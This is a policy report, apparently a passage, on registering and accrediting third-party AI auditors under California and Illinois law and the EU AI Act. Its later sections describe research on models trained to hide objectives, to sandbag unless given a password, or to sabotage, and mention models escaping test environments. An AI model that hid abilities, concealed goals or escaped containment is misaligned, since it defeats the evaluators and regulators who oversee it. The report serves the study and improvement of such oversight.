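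The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the information or access given to the auditor. If this rule had applied to Microsoft's GCC High, the assessors would have had to include their doubts in the written report. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require the auditor to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for ten years.

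#### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency decides whether to investigate. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor and referring the case to the state's Attorney General. Before removal, the agency must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision.

The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the agency depends on somebody noticing bad work and reporting it. A company that received an undeservedly good audit report is unlikely to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are probably the best source of tips. At BF Borgers, for instance, staff who changed the dates on old working papers would have known about the fraud long before any client's investors did. The law therefore forbids a firm to silence or punish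 employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation.

The agency keeps complaints while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. It shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires. It has no duty to publish them, even those it has upheld.

#### Accountants

Accountants licensed in California still have to register, but they can meet the rules on independence by following their own profession's standards. They can also follow those standards for the report, as long as it covers the subjects the law requires. If the agency decides that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

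This spares accounting firms from two overlapping sets of rules. But accountants' weak point, according to the Malackowskis, is knowledge of frontier models. The profession's code requires competence, so an accountant who accepted an AI audit without understanding the subject would violate it. The Board of Accountancy would then have to judge the accountant's knowledge of AI, which it does not usually do.

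### Designation under SB 813

According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for IVO status submits its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and documents that allow the agency to verify the application. Before granting the status, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

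Designation could therefore be evidence of competence. The strength of that evidence will depend on the agency, because the law lists subjects for it to consider but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Before writing the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know where tests tend to fail, but their employers have an interest in lenient assessors.

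The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of false statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, failures to follow standards and lapses in cybersecurity.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly described the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in that version as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the minimum. Legislators dropped the commission and left the work to an existing agency.

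#### The payment rule

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A developer can't, for example, offer $500,000 for a favourable report and half that for a critical one. The developer can still drop an IVO after a critical report. The evaluators' own condition on payment would also allow this.

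SB 813 doesn't mention free computing that developers give to IVOs. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for the use of a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The bill's general requirement that financial relationships must not affect an IVO's judgement might cover such support, but a ban on donated computing would shut out nonprofits that can't buy their own. The agency could allow the credits and require the IVO to disclose them, or require the developer to commit to them before testing begins.

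#### Annual reports

Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods, and disclose any changes to its application and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The law doesn't require it to report the results of its assessments, so legislators could learn how an IVO tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not whether any model failed.

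The IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In any published version, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the original for five years.

#### An audit as evidence in court

An early version of SB 813 would have made certification by an approved body an affirmative defence. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a medicine and the patient's family sued, a certified developer could have defeated the claim even if the family's account of the facts was right. A later version would instead have made the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the family showed otherwise.

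The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case if the auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the family can reply that the auditor never examined the chatbot's advice on doses, or that the auditor found a fault that the developer ignored.

This gives developers some reason to commission an audit voluntarily. The original defence would have given them a much stronger reason, but it would also have made lenient auditors extremely valuable, because they would have been selling protection from lawsuits.

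### The governor's faster timetable

On 18 September, Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Application rules, criteria and suspension procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Auditor registry, fees and complaints page | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered firms | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

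Under the order, the agency must finish setting up the registry by 1 December 2027 and then begin issuing numbers and publishing entries. The Legislature imposed the ban on private firms in a separate section of the law, and the governor's instruction to the agency doesn't bring it forward. For 13 months, auditors should therefore be able to register but not be required to. A firm missing from the list in 2028 isn't necessarily working illegally.

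### The November recommendations

The order also called for advice on further measures, such as requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs on site. In response, the Government Operations Agency prepared an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a report recommending that California set baseline standards for AI companies and that the companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need a licence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continually, have sufficient access to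 the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

That last recommendation would fill the largest gap in the September laws, which allow an auditor and its client to keep a critical report private. An official who read the full findings could also compare reports on similar models and notice an IVO that never found anything wrong. But the state would need staff who can understand the reports and a secure place to keep them. FedRAMP has shown that a small staff can quickly fall behind when it has to judge the assessors' work itself.

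None of this is binding. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. A week later he said four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

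His timetable was optimistic, because all pending bills lapsed when the old legislative session ended on 30 November and members could not introduce new ones until 7 December. The Legislature was due to meet that day for about two hours and then break until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, according to Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised to put independent verification into law. At the beginning of December, however, California had only drafts and did not require any developer to undergo an assessment.

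In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Congress could limit that influence. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. A 19 November outline from one sponsor, Lori Trahan, would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not yet published a text that does this.

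Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks a court challenge is now a bigger risk to the plan than Congress. He openly supports the plan, but his concern is reasonable because President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Mondaq, *Winter AI Wrap*).

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires the AI developers it covers to have an audit every year from 2028. The law sets criteria for the auditor's competence but creates no registry. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms, which investigate and verify what a company has done. The comparison is limited because Illinois developers will have no equivalent of the PCAOB's register and inspection reports. They will have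 to judge for themselves whether a firm meets the criteria, and they may be reluctant to conclude that a convenient, inexpensive firm does not.

California's registry won't fully solve this for Illinois. It will cover audits of compliance with state law, presumably California's, so an Illinois audit might not qualify. However, SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits done for substantially similar requirements. One good audit of a developer's safety framework might then be accepted in both states.

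The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for an external auditor. Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a critical report might be embarrassed but would not break the law.

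### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

The European Union requires outside assessment of certain AI systems and controls who may carry it out. Notified bodies do the assessments, as they do for medical devices.

A candidate applies to the responsible authority in its own country. It lists the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it wants to cover, and includes its accreditation certificate if it has one. The authority checks the candidate's staff, procedures, cybersecurity and insurance. The candidate must be independent of the AI system's provider (the company that puts the system on the market), of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application is based on accreditation and two months if it is based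 on other documents. If none of them objects, the candidate can start work, and the Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list.

The provider may still choose among the notified bodies designated for its kind of system. The assessment goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body examines the provider's quality system and the technical documents for the particular AI system. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model.

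#### The few systems that need one

Most high-risk AI systems don't need a notified body. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, which the law counts as high-risk, assesses its own product. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd or infer their emotions. This exception doesn't cover software that only confirms that a phone's user is its owner. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the notified body's job.

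A provider of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards that cover the requirements. CEN and CENELEC were already late with these standards. If they aren't ready when the rules start to apply, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, every such provider will need a notified body. Late standards increase demand for assessors and make it harder for them to know what to check.

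For AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 adds its requirements to the assessment that the product's own safety law already requires, so an outside body takes part only if that law requires one.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a notified body, supervises developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless they searched early and found nobody suitable.

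#### The postponement

The rules for most high-risk systems, including biometric ones, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed moving that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Mondaq). The change became law on 27 July 2026.

Member states had probably designated few notified bodies under the Act by December 2026, though the exact number is unclear. BSI and DEKRA, which have certified products for decades, had not announced designations, and newer firms are unlikely to be far ahead of them. The postponement gives candidates another 16 months, but a body designated in November 2027 will have almost no time to assess products before the deadline.

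### When medical devices ran short of assessors

The EU has already required assessments before it had enough assessors. Its 2017 medical device regulation, which followed the PIP scandal, made even long-established notified bodies apply again. Applications opened in November 2017, and BSI's British arm became the first body to be designated in January 2019. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 bodies had been designated.

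Most manufacturers could keep using certificates issued under the old directives for a few more years, but the replacements came too slowly. In January 2023 the European Commission published figures collected from notified bodies the previous October. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. At that pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then, or one for every three that expired.

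The real gap was smaller than it appears from those figures, because a new certificate could sometimes replace several old ones and some manufacturers would have dropped old products anyway. It was still large enough to threaten supplies to hospitals. Heart specialists who treat children were particularly worried, because a device that sells a few hundred units a year may not be worth the cost of a new assessment.

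By January 2023 the number of notified bodies had risen to 36, which was still too few. In March the EU extended the old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September.

Frontier AI would need far fewer assessments, because only a handful of companies develop the models. Suppose ten developers each needed a yearly audit by six people, the size of Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, working for four months. Those audits would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full time. If Jacob Krell is right that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and the job takes ten times as much work, the field would need 200 people. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028, and it would be difficult to find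 200 people by then who understand frontier models, can run an audit and don't work for a developer.

When auditors are scarce, each has less to fear from losing a client and can be stricter. But clients wait longer and pay more, and legislators come under pressure to accept weaker auditors or postpone deadlines. The EU postponed its deadline for medical devices, so hospitals may still be buying some devices in 2028 that were certified under the directives in force when TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP.

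## How a registry could work before AI tests are standardised

Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028, and California will allow only registered firms to carry out certain AI audits from 2029. Both rules will take effect whether or not test methods have been standardised. The operator of a registry that opens before then can't guarantee that listed evaluators get the right answer, because evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure most of the important properties of AI systems. The operator can still check which tests an evaluator is able to run and how well it does on problems whose answers someone else already knows.

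### What a registry keeper can check now

A registry entry would be more useful if it named a specific test. An assessor can watch staff measure how many hacking puzzles a model solves in a particular harness, but no assessor could watch a laboratory do everything covered by "accredited for AI safety evaluation", so an entry that broad would be close to worthless. With narrow entries, however, buyers have to combine the tests themselves, and a developer could commission five from five accredited laboratories and still leave out the most serious risk.

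Where a method is too new to have a known right answer, the registry's keeper can judge how an evaluator's staff work. An assessor could ask whether they tried correct and incorrect solutions on each task before using it, and whether people rechecked a sample of the judge model's decisions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Otherwise an evaluator could look at the results first, then count cheating in whichever way gave the figure its client preferred.

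Good procedures don't guarantee accurate results. Accredited chemical and medical laboratories were mostly no more accurate than unaccredited ones. A registry keeper who judges AI evaluators only on their procedures should likewise expect those who pass to be mostly no more accurate than those who don't.

A new evaluator has no past work to judge, so the registry's keeper could list it provisionally, let it work only alongside a fully listed evaluator, and require it to pass two comparisons with other laboratories within a year. If it hasn't passed by then, its listing should lapse. Otherwise, evaluators that nobody wants to reject could stay provisional indefinitely.

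Full entries should also expire quickly, as Singapore's 12-month accreditation does. Test methods need expiry dates too, because an outdated method can produce uninformative results even when a laboratory follows it correctly.

California will publish auditors' procedures but not their reports. A more useful registry would link to past reports, or at least to public summaries, and show any sanctions. It shouldn't publish the test tasks, which could leak into training data, but evaluators can disclose the harness, the scoring rule and how they write tasks.

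### When a changed model needs a new test

AI evaluators face the same patch problem as evaluators of encryption modules, but the changes come faster. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its instructions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

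A quick check after each update is cheaper than a full retest, but it can miss a lot. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model solves 40% of 200 puzzles, and then tries 50 fresh puzzles after each update. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 percentage points. If the laboratory repeats the full test only when the score moves by more than twice that, or about 15 points, it will miss most updates that raise the true success rate from 40% to 50%. With 200 fresh puzzles per check, the threshold falls to about 10 points. The laboratory would then catch such a rise about half the time, at four times the cost.

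The laboratory also has to know when the model has changed. A developer that wants to keep using an accredited result should have to report changes to the model's weights, tools, filters and instructions, and the laboratory should occasionally confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a design that covers both audits and auditors. It has four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, a few weeks' testing of one system, as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

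The requirements for auditors rise with the level. A small team that discloses its conflicts of interest could do an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires accredited evaluators. AAL-3 requires several accredited evaluators, who would work for years, be paid by someone other than the developer, and give their unredacted reports to an oversight body.

Every audit report would state its level, so that readers don't mistake three weeks of testing for a judgement of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. For example, an audit might find that a model refuses to help with an attack in a chat window, but miss that it helps when other software connects it to tools and gives it the attack one step at a time.

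This is an argument against relying on narrow accreditation alone. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and hires specialists for parts of it. A registry built on their plan would need separate entries for lead auditors and specialists, since an excellent tester of hacking ability may not know how to run an audit of a company.

#### Accrediting people

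One proposed accreditation programme has a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. An organisation could qualify through its accredited staff and its quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academic researchers join audits while they train.

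This would help with the shortage of auditors. But an endorsement in cybersecurity shows what a person knows, and an evaluator with well-qualified staff can still use a faulty test harness. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The registry would be much more informative if evaluators had to take part in such comparisons to stay listed.

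#### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and inspect auditors' work. It could also fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. They suggest, as one inspection method, having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat and would reveal more than the PCAOB's usual practice of reading working papers.

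Many of the body's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove them so that no single government controls the body. The SEC has recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, which supports the concern about control by one government. But these governments would have to agree on who may read the secrets of mostly American companies, and the proposal doesn't settle that.

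Brundage and colleagues warn that if the body wrote rigid standards, auditors would turn them into box-ticking, while loose standards would let developers shop for a favourable opinion. They propose fixing the goals and letting the methods change. This is sensible, but goals are hard to enforce. An inspector can agree that auditors must bring out a model's full abilities and still have no basis for deciding whether 20 hours of tuning was enough.

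Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could win business under such a system. Their jobs give them both knowledge of the field and an interest in its growth.

### Other recent proposals

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, co-written by Ziosi, discusses how to make policy when evidence is limited. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may let people come to harm. The report favours rules that produce evidence, such as California's SB 53, which lets developers design their own safeguards but makes them disclose information that officials can verify. It also says California needs stronger evaluators. A registry could help produce evidence and strengthen evaluators if each listed evaluator had to file its comparison results. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its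 advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that experts without ties to developers will be hard to find.

Some proposals would copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the public members may still develop conflicts of interest over time. A body with early access to every developer's models would also become a prime target for spies. A registry's operator could reduce that risk by leaving weights and sensitive reports in the developers' secure facilities and inspecting them there.

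Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts private assessors only if a government approves them and can still act when they fail. It would let federal law override state law only in narrow areas, which could include accrediting evaluators. If Congress overrode state law on accreditation, a federal programme might replace part of California's.

### Proficiency tests with planted behaviours

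AI researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, much as a chemist adds a known amount of lead to clean water, and then ask others to find the misbehaviour without telling them what it is. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a game of this kind. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and also trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.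 A single failure doesn't show whether the cause was poor access, bad luck or less skill, but it is still a good reason for a registry to record what access an evaluator had when it passed a test.

#### Finding models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI that was much harder for the investigators. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal states.

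The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

Extra training on a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But some of the honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator that only wants to know what a model can do could use this technique without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

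#### Automated investigators

AI agents can investigate planted faults more cheaply than people. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the samples were very small. At 95% confidence, detecting three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on two models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

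Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an agent different tools, let it investigate each model, and counted a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
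| Chat, plus conversations collected by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal states meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool needs the deepest access and gave the worst result. Models altered in this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A registry entry that lists only an evaluator's level of access could therefore mislead readers. The registry's keeper also needs evidence that the evaluator can use that access.

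The way researchers had planted the behaviour mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of its attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. So an organiser could make a proficiency test easy or hard without changing the behaviours that evaluators look for.

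#### How a round might work

The organiser first has to establish the right answer. If a model hides its hacking ability unless given a password, the organiser can run the test with and without the password. Taylor and colleagues required the password to produce a gain of at least 10 percentage points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. Such a model is close to the certified reference material that AI testing otherwise lacks, because the organiser can measure the ability that an evaluator should find.

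The round must include models without a planted fault, because otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting a fault in every model. Suppose an evaluator finds the fault in 16 of 20 models with planted faults and wrongly reports one in 3 of 20 clean models. The 95% confidence intervals are 56% to 94% for the detection rate and 3% to 38% for the false-alarm rate. With intervals this wide, the organiser couldn't reliably rank two similar evaluators, but could identify one that was little better than guessing.

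At the pace of the first stage of UK AISI's game, evaluating forty models would take 1,280 person-hours, or about eight months for one person. The organiser could use five models at a time and combine the results over several years, or allow evaluators to use agents. It would have to make new models for each round, since evaluators can practise on published ones like those in AuditBench.

The planted models also need to look ordinary apart from the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two checks. In the first, the organiser tests whether a classifier can distinguish the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems from the original model's; it should do no better than chance. In the second, the organiser looks for traces of the planted behaviour in the differences between the two models' internal states.

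#### Why planted faults may be a poor guide

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found clear traces of narrow training in 33 models, even when the models were reading unrelated text. The paper suggests that ordinary training, which pursues many aims at once, would leave much weaker signals. An evaluator could therefore do well in a proficiency test that uses narrowly trained models by finding those traces, and then miss a fault that had developed gradually.

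Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. UK AISI's model-makers were trying to defeat the investigators and trained the underperformance in directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where an investigator might have noticed it. Taylor and colleagues think models that learn to sandbag accidentally during training might be easier to detect.

So a registry can't simply adjust a pass rate up or down to predict success at finding natural faults. There is some evidence that skill at finding planted faults carries over to natural ones. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also noticed natural ones in Claude 4, such as a tendency to drift into "spiritual bliss". Anthropic described these in its report on the model, but nobody can count the natural faults that both Anthropic and the agent missed.

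Organisers could add models with natural faults that were discovered only after release, as long as the evaluators hadn't read about them. Developers could supply cases they had never made public. Until somebody runs such a test, a good result on planted faults is weaker evidence of an evaluator's competence than a bad result is of incompetence.

### An invented registry entry

Here is an entry for an imaginary laboratory, Larkfield Testing, which holds accreditation for one test.

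| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Full; provisional until February 2028; no sanctions |
| Scope | Measuring the share of hacking puzzles that a language model solves |
| Outside the scope | Attacks on defended networks; judging whether a model is safe to release |
| Method | Version 3.2: 200 fresh puzzles, fixed harness, cheating counts as failure |
| Access needed | The exact version for release, with safeguards off and reasoning visible |
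| Uncertainty | About ±11 percentage points for a model that solves 40% |
| Latest proficiency test | Identified both models that hid their ability; wrongly accused one of three honest models |
| Who pays | Developers; largest client provides 30% of income |
| Expiry | Accreditation: 28 February 2029. Method 3.2: 31 August 2028, or earlier if the puzzles leak |
| Grounds for suspension | Two failed proficiency tests in a row; an unreported escape from the test network; an undisclosed tie to a client; loss of the last qualified puzzle reviewer |

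The uncertainty combines chance error with differences between laboratories. With 200 puzzles, chance contributes a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Suppose a comparison of laboratories that all used version 3.2 found a standard deviation of 4 points between them. The combined standard deviation is √(3.5² + 4²), or about 5.3 points, which Larkfield doubles to cover 95% of plausible values.

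Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for models that solve more than half of such puzzles, and a developer submits a Larkfield report with a score of 40%. The plausible range is 29% to 51%, so the regulator can't quite rule out that the model is over the limit. Based on Larkfield's own 200 results alone, the range would have been only 33% to 47%.

If the developer gives the model a new tool for running programs a month after Larkfield tests it, the laboratory's accreditation remains valid but its report no longer describes the product. A user has to check both that the laboratory is accredited and that the report covers the current version of the product.

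### Whether to start now or wait

#### The case for waiting

The main reason to wait is that a registry could give false assurance. People rely on certificates without reading their scope, as Windows 2000's EAL4 certificate showed. Few would read every row of Larkfield's entry, and an official listing would carry more weight than a testing firm's brochure. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. In California, an audit that follows a recognised standard can already count as evidence in a developer's favour.

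An early registry could also lock in poor testing methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that early design choices can shape policy for a long time, and that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Expiry dates would help only if the registry's keeper had enough staff to approve new methods promptly. NIST's queue for validating encryption modules grew to a year or more, and encryption changes more slowly than AI.

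The paperwork for accreditation might be too much for small evaluators. If it takes half of one employee's time, it takes up 8% of staff time at a six-person nonprofit and less than 0.1% at a 600-person consultancy. The registry could end up listing large firms that have the resources to apply and leaving out the specialists who know how to test models. Free applications and provisional entries would reduce this problem but not remove it.

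The risk that developers will do only the minimum is a weaker reason to delay a registry. Better test methods wouldn't stop them from hiring the cheapest listed evaluator and doing nothing more, which they may well do. Gujarat's auditors had standard ways to measure smoke and still reported false figures.

#### The case for starting

Evaluators find flaws in their methods by comparing results. In the joint exercises, government institutes found faulty puzzles, and a laboratory working alone might have blamed the model for the failures. Competing laboratories have little reason to disclose such mistakes unless they must do so to stay on a registry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, also favours improving evaluation practice and tools alongside longer-term standards.

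A registry could make reports easier to compare even before laboratories agree on standard tests. If every listed evaluator had to state the harness, the model version and the rule for handling cheating, fewer people would compare scores from different harnesses, as people did with GPT-6 Astra's scores.

A registry would also give somebody other than the developer the power to remove a bad evaluator. Developers have more reason to drop a strict evaluator than a careless one. Registry keepers in other industries have been slow to remove anyone, so this benefit depends on clear grounds for suspension and a keeper willing to act on them.

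#### A limited start

It seems better to start the registry now, with voluntary entries for a few narrow tests and compulsory comparisons between laboratories. Legislators should withhold the benefits that make false assurance dangerous, such as permission to release a model or protection in court, until the comparisons show reasonable agreement. Developers could ignore the registry in the meantime, but the EU's experience with medical devices suggests that requiring assessments before there are enough assessors is worse.

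The keeper should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If laboratories follow the same written method and their results still differ by 20 points after two rounds, the keeper should stop listing evaluators in that category.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Condition | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general standard for competent laboratories, and bodies to apply it | Met | Accreditation bodies already use ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories that test biometric systems |
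| A clearly defined quantity to measure | Partly met | Error rates and solved puzzles are clear; "dangerousness" is not |
| Validated methods that other laboratories can follow | Partly met | Biometric tests have them; leading coding benchmarks turned out to have many broken tasks |
| Known agreement between laboratories | Unmet | The institutes' joint exercises didn't have every institute repeat the same agent tests independently |
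| Proficiency tests with known answers | Partly met | Researchers can plant faults, but nobody appears to run regular rounds for evaluators, and natural faults may differ |
| Results that lapse when the model changes | Unmet | Nobody has agreed on which changes require a retest |
| Dependable access to models | Partly met | Some evaluators have deep access, but developers mostly grant it voluntarily and set the terms |
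| Safe test facilities | Partly met | Evaluators know many of the precautions, but models got out of several test environments in 2026 |
| Enough qualified evaluators | Unmet | A handful of small groups do most of the specialist work |
| Evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Unmet | Some evaluators refuse payment, but developers still choose who tests their models |
| A keeper that inspects evaluators and can remove them | Partly met | California will be able to remove auditors, but its law provides for no routine inspections |
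| A public record of methods, reports and sanctions | Partly met | California will publish auditors' procedures, but needn't publish their reports or upheld complaints |
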